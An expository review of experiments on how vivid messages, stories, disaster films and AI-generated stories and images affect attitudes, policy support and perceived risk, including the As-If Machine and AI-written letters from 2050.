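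Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, proposed that a vivid message persuades people if the other information that comes to mind favours its conclusion, and backfires if that information goes against it. In *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (1986), they used the same idea to explain why so many experiments find no effect of vividness. On this account, a film about a rogue AI system could remind one viewer of real software failures and another of implausible robot films, and the two might change their minds in opposite directions.

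### What a meta-analysis of vividness found

*Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. The vivid messages used photographs, concrete wording, personal testimony or sound, and the plain ones used abstract wording, diagrams or statistics. Vivid messages moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than plain ones, and intentions by 0.39 more. The attitude effect means that about 62% of the people who received the vivid message were more favourable to its position than the average person who received the plain one. Without the outlying experiments, the effects fell to 0.17 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions, which lowers the 62% to about 57%.

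The lower figures are probably the better guide. Blondé and Girandola left out experiments that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages, which removed some null findings. Smaller studies also tended to show larger effects, a common sign that journals have published significant results and rejected null ones. A statistical test for such bias fell just short of significance (p = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions). Blondé and Girandola therefore consider bias unlikely, but results that close to the threshold are weak evidence against it.

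The effects varied widely, and about three quarters of the variation went beyond what chance would produce. Vividness had larger effects in experiments where participants remembered more of the message or had more favourable thoughts about it, as Kisielius and Sternthal's account predicts, though fewer than ten experiments measured each. Its effect on attitudes was 0.41 standard deviations larger for positive topics, such as a product on sale, than for negative ones, such as a disease. Whether the images fitted the argument made no detectable difference, which is evidence against Smith and Shaffer's explanation holding generally.

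Vividness may also affect judgments only after a delay, as it did in one study that Blondé and Girandola describe. They also describe two experiments in which people rated a vivid message as more persuasive, but their attitudes changed no more than those of people who received the plain version. An official who is impressed by a generated film may therefore misjudge its influence on the public.

These averages are for attitudes, meaning evaluations of something such as a product or smoking, and intentions, meaning plans to act. Neither is a judgment of how likely a harm is, so none of the averages estimates how much vividness inflates such judgments. More than half of the experiments on attitudes concerned products, and about four fifths of all the samples consisted of students.

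### Absorption in a story

A story can persuade without making an argument, because readers draw their own conclusions from its events. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, proposed that stories persuade through narrative transportation, a state in which attention, feelings and mental images all centre on the story. They suggested that absorbed readers are less inclined to dispute what they read, can feel as if the story were personal experience, and come to care about its characters. They measured transportation by asking readers to rate 15 statements, such as "I could picture myself in the scene of the events", from 1 to 7.

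Three of their four experiments used a true story from a book by the surgeon Sherwin Nuland, in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death at a shopping mall. Afterwards, readers estimated how often someone is stabbed to death in the United States and at a mall in Ohio. These estimates make the experiments more relevant to perceived risk than most research on persuasion. In all three, the half of readers who were more absorbed in the story thought stabbings were more frequent than the other half did, by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. The experiments had 97, 69 and 274 participants, and the gap in the smallest one could be due to chance.

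These gaps don't show that the story raised anyone's estimate. None of the three experiments had a comparison group that hadn't read it, and people who already thought violence was common might find it more absorbing. Green and Brock tested this second possibility with 50 students who had stated their beliefs five to nine weeks earlier. Those beliefs did not predict how absorbed the students became, and the more absorbed students changed their views more on whether psychiatric patients need supervision and whether the world is just. Green and Brock do not report such a change in beliefs about how often stabbings happen.

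Their second experiment tested whether absorbed readers are less critical. After reading, participants circled every passage that rang false. The more absorbed half circled 4.1 passages on average, and the less absorbed half circled 10.5. People who enjoy hard thinking circled about as many as everyone else, so being analytical may offer little protection.

Labels made little difference either. Green and Brock presented the stabbing to some readers as a newspaper report and to others as a short story, and in the third experiment also as a doctor's dream. Readers were equally absorbed in every version, and their beliefs mostly did not differ by label. Many forgot which label they had seen. In the fourth experiment, participants had to confirm before reading that they understood whether their story was fact or fiction, and fiction still changed their beliefs as much as fact did. Labeling a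 generated scenario as invented may therefore do little to limit its influence, although none of the labels in these experiments told readers how likely the events were.

The fourth experiment was also the only one to change absorption deliberately and successfully. In its story, a boy and his dog are stranded on an ice floe without food and refuse to kill each other. Some participants read it normally, while others looked for words too hard for a ten-year-old, which made them less absorbed. On a seven-point scale of agreement with the story's values, such as loyalty to friends, normal readers averaged 4.86, those looking for hard words 4.65, and people who had not read the story 4.50. Those looking for hard words also remembered slightly less of the story. When Green and Brock adjusted for that, the evidence for a difference in beliefs weakened (p = 0.10 with one measure of comprehension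 and 0.04 with another). This is reasonable evidence that absorption changes values, but the experiment did not test judgments of risk.

Green and Brock described absorbed readers as temporarily losing access to facts about the real world, but researchers have since modified the theory. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) describes absorption as a state that rises and falls during a story, and cites a study in which more absorbed people also thought more about themselves and the real world. Someone whose own experience contradicts the story may stop being absorbed and start criticising it, so a payments engineer watching a film about failing card networks may react very differently from a general audience. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, a study of 152 students who read about a gay man's return to his college fraternity, the more absorbed readers rated the story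 as more realistic.

### Stories against statistics

Blondé and Girandola's collection includes three experiments that directly compare a story or anecdote with statistics. Among 118 Dutch internet users, the story raised intentions by 2.22 standard deviations more than the statistics did, an implausibly large effect for a single message. In the other two experiments, with 181 and 190 American students, the differences in attitude were 0.12 and −0.08, both too small to distinguish from zero. Across the whole collection, personal testimony had a larger effect on intentions than other forms of vividness, by about 0.45. But that comparison is based on five experiments, including the Dutch one, and testimony had no reliable advantage for attitudes.

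The evidence that stories persuade more than statistics is weak, though it is stronger for what people plan to do than for what they think. For judgments of probability, the bigger problem may be that a story about one victim gives almost no information about how common a harm is, while a statistic gives the proportion of people affected. Even if the two were equally persuasive, someone who received only the story would have less to base an estimate on.

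Jones (2013) directly measured the perceived risk of climate change. Participants received either a list of facts or one of three stories written to suit different cultural outlooks. The stories influenced perceptions of risk and policy preferences chiefly through their heroes. The design is close to the test of invariance that generated scenarios need, but unlike a list of facts, a story with a hero also suggests who should be in charge and which solution is right.

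### The Day After

Films reach far more people than experiments do, and two disaster films were popular enough for researchers to survey their audiences. The first was *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear war. More than 80 million people watched it when the American network ABC broadcast it in November 1983.

Adams and colleagues (1984), in *Before and After "The Day After"*, telephoned people nationwide on the evening of the broadcast, 510 before it and 418 afterwards. They found no change in opinions on a nuclear freeze or unilateral disarmament, or in how likely or severe people thought a nuclear war would be. The one significant shift helped President Reagan, whose arms policy many had expected the film to damage. The share of people who named neither Reagan nor his rival Walter Mondale as more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from 47% to 58%. *Before and after the day after*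 (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), the published version of the research, also examined messages to the White House, Congress, the network and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement against nuclear weapons.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, reached a different conclusion. They surveyed households two weeks before the film's broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. Respondents' estimates of the probability of nuclear war had changed. They also thought about nuclear war more, considered survival less likely and less desirable, and felt less able to help prevent a war. Many of these changes appeared among both viewers and non-viewers.

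The two results are compatible if much of the influence came from the publicity. Overpeck (2012) describes weeks of media coverage around the film and greater public involvement in the debate on nuclear arms. Just before the broadcast, Adams and colleagues interviewed people who had already been exposed to that coverage, so the survey could detect only what the film added in one evening. Surveys of that size can also miss shifts of five or six percentage points. Schofield and Pavelchak began earlier, so they could pick up the effect of the publicity, but also the effects of any other news in the period. In a University of Chicago master's thesis, Powell notes that the feeling that nuclear war was imminent had peaked in 1982 and was already declining when the film appeared.

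Adams later polled viewers of *Amerika*, a 1987 ABC series about a United States under Soviet occupation. Watching it did not increase support for higher military spending. According to a 1987 commentary from the EPPC, an American think tank, 15% of people said before the series that military spending was too low, and 15% of those who had watched it said so afterwards.

### The Day After Tomorrow

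In *The Day After Tomorrow*, a Hollywood film released in May 2004, global warming shuts down the ocean circulation that includes the Gulf Stream, and a new ice age begins almost at once. For *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow*, Leiserowitz (2004) surveyed representative samples of Americans a week before the release and again four weeks later, with extra interviews of people who had seen the film. In a later account for *The State of SIE*, a site about films with social aims, Leiserowitz reports that 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of people who had not seen the film. Viewers were also more likely to believe that warming could stop the Gulf Stream or bring on an ice age.

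People choose which films to see, and those already worried about the climate may have been more eager to see this one. The website Big Think gives the example of *Fahrenheit 9/11*, a documentary critical of President George W. Bush, which very few Republicans went to see. The gap remained after Leiserowitz adjusted for demographic and political differences, but such adjustments don't remove differences in climate worry among people of the same age, income and party.

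Even if the film caused the whole gap of 11 percentage points, it would have raised the national figure by only about one point, because about 10% of Americans saw it. Gallup (2007) recorded a much larger change. The share of Americans who worried a great deal about global warming rose ten points between 2004 and 2006 and another five by March 2007, reaching 41%. The share had already been 40% in 2000, before the film existed, and had then dropped to 33%.

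As with *The Day After*, the publicity came before the film. Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004), who studied the later film's effect on the German public, note that a huge media debate was under way by the time it opened. Hart and Leiserowitz found that traffic to six websites about global warming was higher from 10 days before the release until 19 days after it. Leiserowitz mentions another national survey four months after the release but gives no results from it, so his account does not show whether the gap in concern lasted.

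For *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Lowe, Brown and colleagues asked 300 people at a cinema in Norwich, England, the same questions just before and just after they watched the film, rather than comparing viewers with people who had not seen it. Some also joined discussion groups a month later. After the film, people were significantly more concerned about climate change and other environmental risks, but they thought extreme events caused by climate change were less likely.

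Within a few hours, the same people became more concerned but gave lower estimates of likelihood, so whether the film seemed to raise or lower perceived risk depended on which question a researcher asked. Neither change can confidently be called inflation or deflation, because there was no agreed figure to compare the answers with. Lowe and colleagues mention a survey of specialists on abrupt climate change in which several declined to give probabilities because they thought the science too uncertain.

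The British and American results appear to conflict, since Leiserowitz found more belief in an ice age among people who had seen the film. But part of the difference between American viewers and non-viewers may have existed before the film came out, and the two studies asked different questions.

### Frightening depictions and discounted risks

Lowe and colleagues report that filmgoers had difficulty separating the science from the fiction. People may have judged extreme climate events less likely after the film because they treated its sudden ice age as typical of such events and found it hard to believe. This explanation is untested, but it resembles the result of the experiment on pets, in which the ill-fitting example of horses lowered students' estimates.

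People may also turn away because a message is unpleasant. Smith and Shaffer suggest that revolting or disturbing images can make people unwilling to think about a message at all. The Conversation's *Climate change is not all disaster and uncertainty* describes a report led by the journalist James Painter, which estimated that 82% of newspaper articles on climate change used the frames of disaster and uncertainty. The report warned that "disaster messages can be a turnoff" and recommended using the language of risk instead, to direct readers to the costs of acting and of failing to act.

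Research on fear appeals, which are messages that try to persuade people by describing a threat, gives a partial answer. Meta-analyses have generally found that frightening messages change attitudes and intentions in the recommended direction, and that they work better when they also describe something effective people can do. Blondé and Girandola's data on vividness are similar. Of the 15 experiments that measured attitudes to negative topics such as illness, six found the vivid message less persuasive than the plain one, but the difference was statistically significant only in Frey and Eagly's experiment.

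These findings are about persuasion, not belief in the danger. Someone can stop smoking after a frightening advertisement and still underestimate their risk of cancer. Such experiments also usually give advice that one person can follow, such as taking a medical test. Nuclear war and the loss of control over an AI system have no remedy of that kind. After *The Day After*, people felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war but were more likely to say they intended to campaign against one. After *The Day After Tomorrow*, many people in the Norwich study wanted to act on climate change, but Lowe and colleagues concluded that the public lacked information on what to do.

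## Experiments with stories written by AI

An AI model can write a different story for each reader, with the reader's job, town or children in it, whereas a disaster film shows every viewer the same events. Two teams have tested such stories in large preregistered experiments, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collected data. In one, people wrote the story together with an AI system, and the risk came to feel closer to their own lives. In the other, people read finished letters from the future and felt more empathy for future generations, but their support for climate policy did not change.

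### Writing about one's own life

Before writing with the As-If Machine, participants filled in a form about themselves. In the satellite experiment, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked which service they relied on most, how much cash they would have if card readers failed, and whom they would most want to reach. The system's four AI agents used these answers to write an opening scene, such as a failed card payment on an ordinary day, and a short plot that participants didn't see. The agent that suggested continuations used the form, the plot and the text so far. In early tests, people objected when it completed "I was..." with a feeling they didn't have, so the researchers instructed it to leave thoughts and emotions to the participant.

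The researchers chose severe events in advance, and their instructions to the agents did not address how probable those events were. The instructions for the science-funding story specified a 14-month wait for a specialist, caused by the loss of a federal training grant. Those for the satellite story specified failed card payments on the first day, then power cuts and empty shelves, with no repair or rescue.

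One of the two control groups read a story written by experts. The science funding story was about a girl who recovered from cancer after a new immunotherapy, and the satellite story was a NATO workshop's account of everyday life during an attack. The other group used the same writing system to write about an unrelated subject, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. This second control helps separate the effect of the topic from the effect of spending several minutes writing with an AI system.

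The table shows how much higher the As-If Machine group scored than each control group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Topic | Against the expert story | Against unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological closeness | Science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Psychological closeness | Satellite attack | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Policy support | Science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Policy support | Satellite attack | 0.54 | 0.67 |

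The satellite effects are visible in the raw answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who had written about an attack rated the personal importance of satellite cybersecurity at 83 on average, compared with 72 for those who read the expert story and 69 for those who wrote about something else. Their willingness to vote against a candidate who had cut funding for it averaged 72, compared with 62 for those who read the expert story and 58 for those who wrote about something else.

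The expert story on science funding is an imperfect comparison because it described a benefit of research, whereas the co-written stories described harm from a funding cut. Some of the difference may therefore come from the subject. The satellite comparison is fairer because both texts described daily life during an attack. But the researchers still tested the system as a whole, so they cannot say how much of the effect came from the personal details, the opening scene or the act of writing.

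### Unfamiliar topics and settled opinions

The stories had more influence on people who knew little about the topic. Nearly half of the participants in each experiment rated their familiarity with it at 1 or 2 out of 7. In the science-funding experiment, closeness in this group was 0.55 standard deviations higher than after the expert story, and policy support was 0.32 higher. Among the other participants, the differences were 0.16 and zero. The satellite story also increased policy support more among the less familiar participants (0.68 against 0.47), but that gap could be due to chance. People who know little about a technology have more to learn from a scenario and fewer facts to check it against, so a larger effect on them could reflect either learning or inflated judgments.

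Other evidence fits the researchers' suspicion that opinions on science funding were more settled. In the control groups, political ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in attitudes to science funding, compared with 0.7% for satellite cybersecurity. In their written comments, 13.7% of participants in the science-funding experiment referred to a view or knowledge they already had, compared with 6.5% in the satellite experiment. The researchers also found little sign that changes to the interface or differences between the two samples explained the gap. But they did not experimentally vary how settled people's opinions were.

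Feeling close to the issue was more strongly linked to policy support than absorption in the story was. In a statistical model of both experiments, most of the system's indirect effect on policy support ran through closeness alone. But participants answered all of these questions in one sitting, so the model cannot establish that feeling close to an issue caused them to support the policy.

Participants answered the questions immediately after the writing, and the researchers did not contact them again. The effects may have faded within days. The researchers also did not ask for probabilities, a gap they could have filled by asking all three groups to estimate the chance of an attack in the next ten years.

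### Specific details and credibility

Specific details made the stories easier to picture, but they also gave participants something to doubt. In the science-funding experiment, 29% of the substantive comments on what had worked praised specifics such as the 14-month wait, while 22% of the comments on what had not worked called the wait unrealistic. Some participants accepted that waits can be long but doubted that funding cuts were the cause. Because participants steered their own stories, a detail could also stop fitting the plot. One participant found the wait too long for the problems they had described.

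Participants in the satellite experiment objected more to the scale and speed of the collapse. One called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable" and added that things "wouldn't fall apart within hours". Such doubts were the most common complaint, making up 37% of the substantive criticisms, or 29 comments from a group of 298 people. The complaint about the 14-month wait also accounts for about 29 comments, from a group of 333. In each experiment, roughly one participant in ten volunteered that the story was implausible, though others may have had doubts they did not mention.

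Despite these doubts, average policy support rose most in the satellite experiment. Participants who rated their story as more realistic also tended to feel closer to the issue and to support the policy more. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a striking detail can move most people while putting off a minority, a difference that an average can hide.

Personal detail can also displace the information that people need to judge a risk. In the science-funding experiment, about 13% of the criticisms came from participants who had focused on their own predicament and lost sight of funding as a public issue. In the satellite experiment, 17% of the criticisms concerned stories that did not explain how an attack caused the disruption or how policy could prevent it. After reading such a story, a participant could clearly picture an evening without card payments but know no more about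 how hard it is to attack a satellite network.

### Letters from 2050

Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tested stories that people only read. They recruited 3,000 American parents with a child aged 15 or under and gave each parent two versions of the year 2050. In the good version, the public had supported a package of climate policies, and in the bad one it had rejected them. Both drew on the En-ROADS climate simulator.

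One group read each future as a list of short factual statements, such as "Global temperatures have stabilized". A second read letters from an unnamed person living in 2050, which the researchers had generated with OpenAI's GPT-4. The third read letters written as if by their own child as an adult, with the child's name and city filled in. In the good future, the child had recently married under trees planted in a reforestation project. In the bad one, the wedding took place indoors because of air pollution, and the forest had burned down in "the great fires of 2039".

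Both kinds of letter increased empathy with people living in 2050. Average empathy on a seven-point scale was 5.28 among parents who read the factual report, 5.90 among those who read the stranger's letters and 5.81 among those who read their child's. Support for the policy package was almost identical in the three groups, at 5.78, 5.78 and 5.73 out of 7. At the end, parents could give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity, and 46% did so after the report, compared with 50% and 51% after the letters, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Letters from the parents' own child did no better than letters from a stranger.

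Parents rated the good future 0.42 points less likely on a seven-point scale after the stranger's letters than after the report, and 0.30 points less likely after the child's letters, differences of roughly 0.2 standard deviations. Ratings of the bad future rose by 0.18 and 0.10 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs a replication. It is still one of the few measurements of how an AI-written story affects perceived likelihood, and it shows that a story can make people more pessimistic about an outcome without making them more willing to act.

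Powdthavee and colleagues suggest that contrasting futures within one message may make the good one seem harder to reach. But the parents who read the factual report also saw both futures. Another possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is the wording of the letters. The letter about the bad future describes how the policies failed as industry fought the taxes, fossil fuel companies spread misinformation, and politicians reversed the cuts to military spending. The letter about the good future mentions only that governments "finally came together", and the factual report leaves out most of this political history. According to support theory, spelling out how one outcome could happen makes people judge the alternative less likely.

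If that explanation is right, the fall is hard to classify as a distortion. The letters and the report contained different information, so the experiment is not a clean test of invariance. Parents who had never considered how an industry might defeat a climate policy could reasonably become less hopeful after reading about it. They could also have given too much weight to one invented account of the next 25 years.

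### Who remained in the analysis

Of the 3,000 parents, 2,422 passed attention and data-quality checks. As planned, the researchers analysed only the 1,654 who had opened both futures. This left 659 people who read the report, 515 who read the stranger's letters and 480 who read the child's. If the 2,422 were divided evenly among the three groups, about 82% of the report group stayed in the analysis, compared with 64% and 59% of the letter groups.

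This matters because random assignment makes groups comparable only if everyone assigned to them is counted. The letters were much longer than the report, so parents who opened both letters may have been more patient, or more interested in climate change, than those who opened both lists. If they were also gloomier about climate politics to begin with, the good future would have seemed less likely to them whatever they read. The bias could also hide an effect if the letters put off the parents who were easiest to persuade, because their policy support would not appear in the results.

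The remaining groups were similar in income, education and political identity, and adjusting for such characteristics did not change the main results. This is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers did not ask parents about their climate expectations before the experiment. Planning the filter in advance kept the researchers from choosing it to suit the results, but it did not make the groups comparable. Comparing all 2,422 people by assigned group would avoid this problem.

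### Why the two studies had different results

Parents who read the letters could not picture life in 2050 any more vividly than parents who read the report, and the two groups saw climate change as equally distant. The As-If Machine did make its subject feel closer.

Part of the reason may be that its participants wrote instead of reading. They had to decide what they would do next, and 23% of the favourable comments in the satellite experiment were about rehearsing their own response. The As-If Machine also made more use of personal details, building the plot around a person's routines, cash and relatives, whereas the child's letter was nearly identical to the stranger's letter except for an added name, city and wedding. The parents rated the realism of the child's letter at 4.55 out of 7.

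*Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences* offers some support for this explanation. It compared AI and human stories, and found that stories ChatGPT generated in response to a person's own story drew 0.67 standard deviations more empathy than AI-written stories retrieved from a collection.

A second likely reason is that participants already had settled opinions. Climate policy is familiar and politically divisive in the United States, and average support was already 5.78 out of 7 after the factual report. The result resembles that of the science-funding experiment, in which writing about the issue increased policy support by only 0.10 standard deviations compared with unrelated writing. It differs sharply from the result of the satellite experiment, whose topic most participants had rarely thought about.

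Participants in the As-If Machine experiments wrote only about a harm, which gives a reason to prevent it. The parents read about both a harm and a success, and the success came with higher income taxes. This could also have weakened the letters' effect on policy support compared with a single frightening story. But it cannot explain why the letters did no better than the report, which presented the same two futures.

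The two teams also used different comparisons. Powdthavee and colleagues compared their letters with a report that contained much of the same information, while the largest effects of the As-If Machine come from comparisons with people who had read nothing about the topic. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most.

### When readers know that AI wrote the story

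Telling readers that AI wrote a story might weaken its effect. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans tested this in 16 experiments with 27,491 people, published as *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026). Participants rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped write it, mainly because it seemed less authentic. According to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, the average drop was 6.2%, and nothing the team tried reliably reduced it. They collected the data between March 2023 and June 2024, when fewer people were used to reading AI-written text.

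An AI label may do less harm to stories about unfamiliar worlds. In one of the 16 experiments, described in the paper's *Online Appendix*, the label lowered ratings of creativity and enjoyment less when the characters were aliens than when they were human. In *I, ChatGPT*, Appel, Malecki and colleagues cite similar evidence on narrative transportation, from earlier experiments by two members of their team. There, an AI label made readers less absorbed in stories set in the present, by about 0.45 standard deviations, but had a smaller effect on science fiction. A label may therefore weaken a scenario about advanced AI less than one about a hospital appointment.

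A more recent experiment found no reliable penalty for the AI label. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people a very short story by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and attributed it to a human author, to the AI or to nobody. The average rating was 4.72 out of 7 with the human label and 4.52 with the AI label. This gap of about 4% is too small for an experiment of this size to detect, so the result is compatible with the larger study.

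The label did change how much work people thought had gone into the story. The typical estimate was 148 minutes when the label named a human author, 6 minutes when it named an AI, and 75 minutes when there was no label. The AI had written every story. Some people treat a polished scenario as a sign that somebody takes the risk seriously. An AI label appears to correct that inference if readers notice it, but 43 of the 300 people originally recruited could not correctly recall who the label said the author was.

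Chu and Liu tested belief, rather than enjoyment, in three preregistered experiments published in 2024. Readers who thought a story came from AI were less absorbed in it, argued against it more and agreed less with the beliefs it implied. Labeling a story as AI-written had this effect even when a person had written it, as Chu explained in the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*.

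Labeling a message as AI-written seems to weaken factual arguments less than stories. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes. The messages shifted support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The shift was about one point smaller when people thought an AI had written the message than when they thought a human expert had, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly everyone believed the label, so disbelief does not explain the result. Older participants responded less to messages labeled as AI-written than to those labeled as human-written. The researchers warn that the AI label might weaken more personal appeals to a greater extent than it weakened their evidence-based messages.

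These two results suggest that labels protect readers more against stories than against arguments, but the experiments differed in models, topics and outcomes. Neither measured how likely readers thought a harm was, and a label that makes people like a scenario less may not change their estimate of the risk.

Disclosing AI authorship may hurt personal writing most. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers often felt that using AI for emotionally significant messages violated social expectations, and many saw extensive use as a sign of laziness. A letter that claims to come from the reader's own child seems especially likely to provoke this reaction, although Powdthavee and colleagues did not measure trust or discomfort. Disclosure may also lead people to imagine less. In *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, listeners were less likely to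 picture a story while hearing a piece labeled as AI-composed, regardless of who had composed it.

AI-written stories can also be less absorbing when readers aren't told that AI wrote them. In 2023, Appel and colleagues had 100 students and ChatGPT write short stories from the same prompts, then gave 380 people one story each. Readers were less absorbed in ChatGPT's stories, which the researchers attributed to its using personal pronouns less often. The model was GPT-3.5, which much stronger systems have since replaced, so the gap may have closed.

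Co-writing may avoid some of these problems. Participants in the As-If Machine experiments knew they were working with AI and supplied the first-person perspective themselves. Even those with unfavourable views of AI felt closer to the issue than people who had read the expert story, by 0.53 standard deviations for science funding and 0.41 for satellites. Accepting more of the AI's text made no difference to how close the issue felt.

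## Experiments with AI-made pictures and video

Researchers have also tested AI-made images of greener cities and climate disasters, and videos with synthetic faces and voices. They have mostly measured support, emotion and trust. The most direct evidence on how likely people think an event is comes from an experiment with ordinary photographs.

### Car-free streets

*AI-generated visuals of car-free US cities help improve support for sustainable policies* (Dubey, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments testing whether pictures of a policy's results would increase support for it. The 3,129 American participants read about a hypothetical bill to expand public transport, improve sidewalks, and build bus and bike lanes on major roads. The researchers deliberately made the bill ambitious and provocative.

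For each proposal, participants saw a picture of a well-known American street as it is now, then a description of the change. One group read a short text, a second saw a simple cartoon, and a third saw a photorealistic picture in which the image model DALL-E 2 had redrawn the street for pedestrians and public transport. The researchers did not tell participants that AI had made these pictures.

| Average answer | Text | Cartoon | AI-made picture |
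|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the bill, 1 to 10 (first experiment) | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Support among Republicans (first experiment) | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Republicans willing to sign a petition (first experiment) | 17.6% | 16.7% | 32.5% |
| Helped me imagine the outcome, 1 to 10 (second experiment) | 7.0 | 6.6 | 8.4 |
| The bill would improve my life, 1 to 10 (second experiment) | 5.2 | 5.4 | 6.0 |

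The AI-made pictures raised support by about a third of a standard deviation compared with text, but by only about an eighth compared with the cartoons, so the cartoons alone produced more than half of the gain over text. However, the cartoons had no effect on support among Republicans. The second experiment, which was preregistered and used new pictures from another model, Stable Diffusion, confirmed the overall result. Its Republican participants, about 100 in each group, showed a similar pattern, but not every difference was statistically significant.

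Metze and Rojas-Padilla (2024) welcomed the findings in *Visualizing greener cities*, a commentary published with the paper, and asked which kinds of image work best, why these ones worked, whether it matters who makes and spreads them, and why Republicans responded differently. The experiments can't establish why the AI-made pictures worked, because they differed from the cartoons in realism, composition and many other ways. Dubey and colleagues checked only that the two sets were similarly colourful.

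Metze and Rojas-Padilla also misreport the result for Republicans, writing that the cartoons raised their support too. They describe the study as transparent about who created the images, although participants did not learn that an AI model had made them. Later experiments suggest that this matters, because people respond differently to an image once they suspect that AI made it.

### What a picture is evidence of

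Dubey and colleagues did not ask how likely the bill was to pass, or how likely it was to produce streets like those in the pictures. The pictures provide no evidence on either question, or on what the project would cost, where the traffic would go or whether the city would finish the work. They do show what a street might look like without cars, which is useful to someone who couldn't imagine it, and that person may reasonably decide that they would like to live there. A photograph of an existing car-free street at least proves that such a street is possible, whereas an image model can generate whatever street the user requests, including one that would flood every winter.

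In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness* (2012), Newman, Garry and colleagues asked people to decide quickly whether claims such as "This famous person is alive" were true. People were more inclined to judge a claim true when the celebrity's name appeared with a photograph of them at work, even though the photograph was no evidence either way. Short verbal descriptions had a similar effect, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. The researchers speculate that both photographs and descriptions help people generate "pseudo evidence" for a claim.

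This "truthiness" effect has held up in several replications, according to the review in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*. The review also covers an early study in which brain images made the reasoning in neuroscience articles seem sounder, and a large replication that found little or no such effect. *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts* describes truthiness as an effect on rapid judgments of difficult claims, so the effect may be weaker for an official who has a week to assess a scenario.

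In one set of truthiness experiments, *Evidence that photos promote rosiness for claims about the future* (2016), Newman, Azad and colleagues had people judge claims that the price of a commodity such as manganese would rise or fall. A photograph of the commodity made people more likely to believe positive claims but had very little effect on their belief in negative ones. Participants judged whether each claim was true, which is close to judging how likely it was. If the pattern extends to technology, pictures would increase belief in promised benefits more than in predicted harms. But commodity prices aren't frightening, so the result may not carry over to disasters.

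### Floods, fires and hurricanes

*ClimateGAN* (2021) presents an AI system that adds floodwater to photographs of real places. Its developers report that people who saw an image of their own home flooded were more likely to regard climate change as a real threat to their livelihood, and more likely to act. They describe these results as preliminary and give no figures. Regarding climate change as a threat is also different from estimating how likely a flood is.

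Larger experiments gave less encouraging results. Bünzli and Eppler (2026) ran three with 2,580 Americans for *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*. In the first, 534 people read a call for climate action, either alone or with a schematic or near-photographic AI-made picture of a flooded city. On seven-point scales, the schematic pictures raised fear, sadness, guilt and despair by 0.69 points and the realistic ones by 1.05.

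The realistic pictures also made people feel that the message threatened their freedom to choose, and those who felt this tended to respond with anger and counter-arguments, which psychologists call reactance. The two responses seem to have offset each other. Willingness to make personal sacrifices for the climate averaged 4.2 out of 7 with text alone, 4.6 with a schematic picture and 4.5 with a realistic one, and neither increase was statistically significant after adjustment for age, politics and similar factors. A second experiment, with 552 people and pictures of fires, hurricanes and floods, also found no significant effect on willingness.

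The third experiment, with 1,494 people, added a version of the realistic pictures labeled "created by artificial intelligence". Bünzli and Eppler asked the people who saw unlabeled pictures what they thought they were looking at. The 148 who took the picture for a photograph averaged 4.9 on willingness to make sacrifices, while those who suspected AI or were unsure averaged 4.3. People who saw text alone averaged 4.8, and those who saw a labeled picture averaged 4.6.

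Bünzli and Eppler conclude that suspicion reduces support, but they did not assign anyone to be suspicious. People who already distrust climate campaigns may be quicker to call a picture fake, and they would have been less willing to make sacrifices anyway. A fairer comparison is between everyone who saw an unlabeled picture and everyone who read only the text. If the three groups were about the same size at the start, average willingness was roughly 4.5 with an unlabeled picture, compared with 4.8 for text alone. By this estimate, the pictures reduced willingness in the third experiment, however much suspicion contributed.

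These results appear to conflict with those of Dubey and colleagues, whose realistic pictures worked better than cartoons. But Dubey and colleagues showed people an attractive outcome and asked whether they supported a bill, whereas Bünzli and Eppler showed a catastrophe and asked for sacrifices. Bünzli and Eppler also suggest that people resist disaster pictures less when they make the pictures themselves, which would fit the results of the As-If Machine.

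Bünzli and Eppler measured perceived climate risk, meaning the harm people thought climate change could cause, but not how likely they thought any particular disaster was. Perceived risk was high in every group, including the one that saw no picture, so there was little room for it to increase.

One experiment that did measure probability estimates used real photographs. In *Wildfire imagery reduces risk information-seeking among homeowners as property wildfire risk increases*, Byerly Flint, Champ and colleagues (2022) asked 440 homeowners to imagine living in a wildfire-prone area and receiving a postcard from the fire department. Those whose postcard showed a burning house were 2.3 points more worried on a 0–10 scale than those who saw an aerial view of a town, and rated their imagined home 0.8 points riskier. The two groups gave about the same estimates of the probability of a wildfire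 and the chance of damage.

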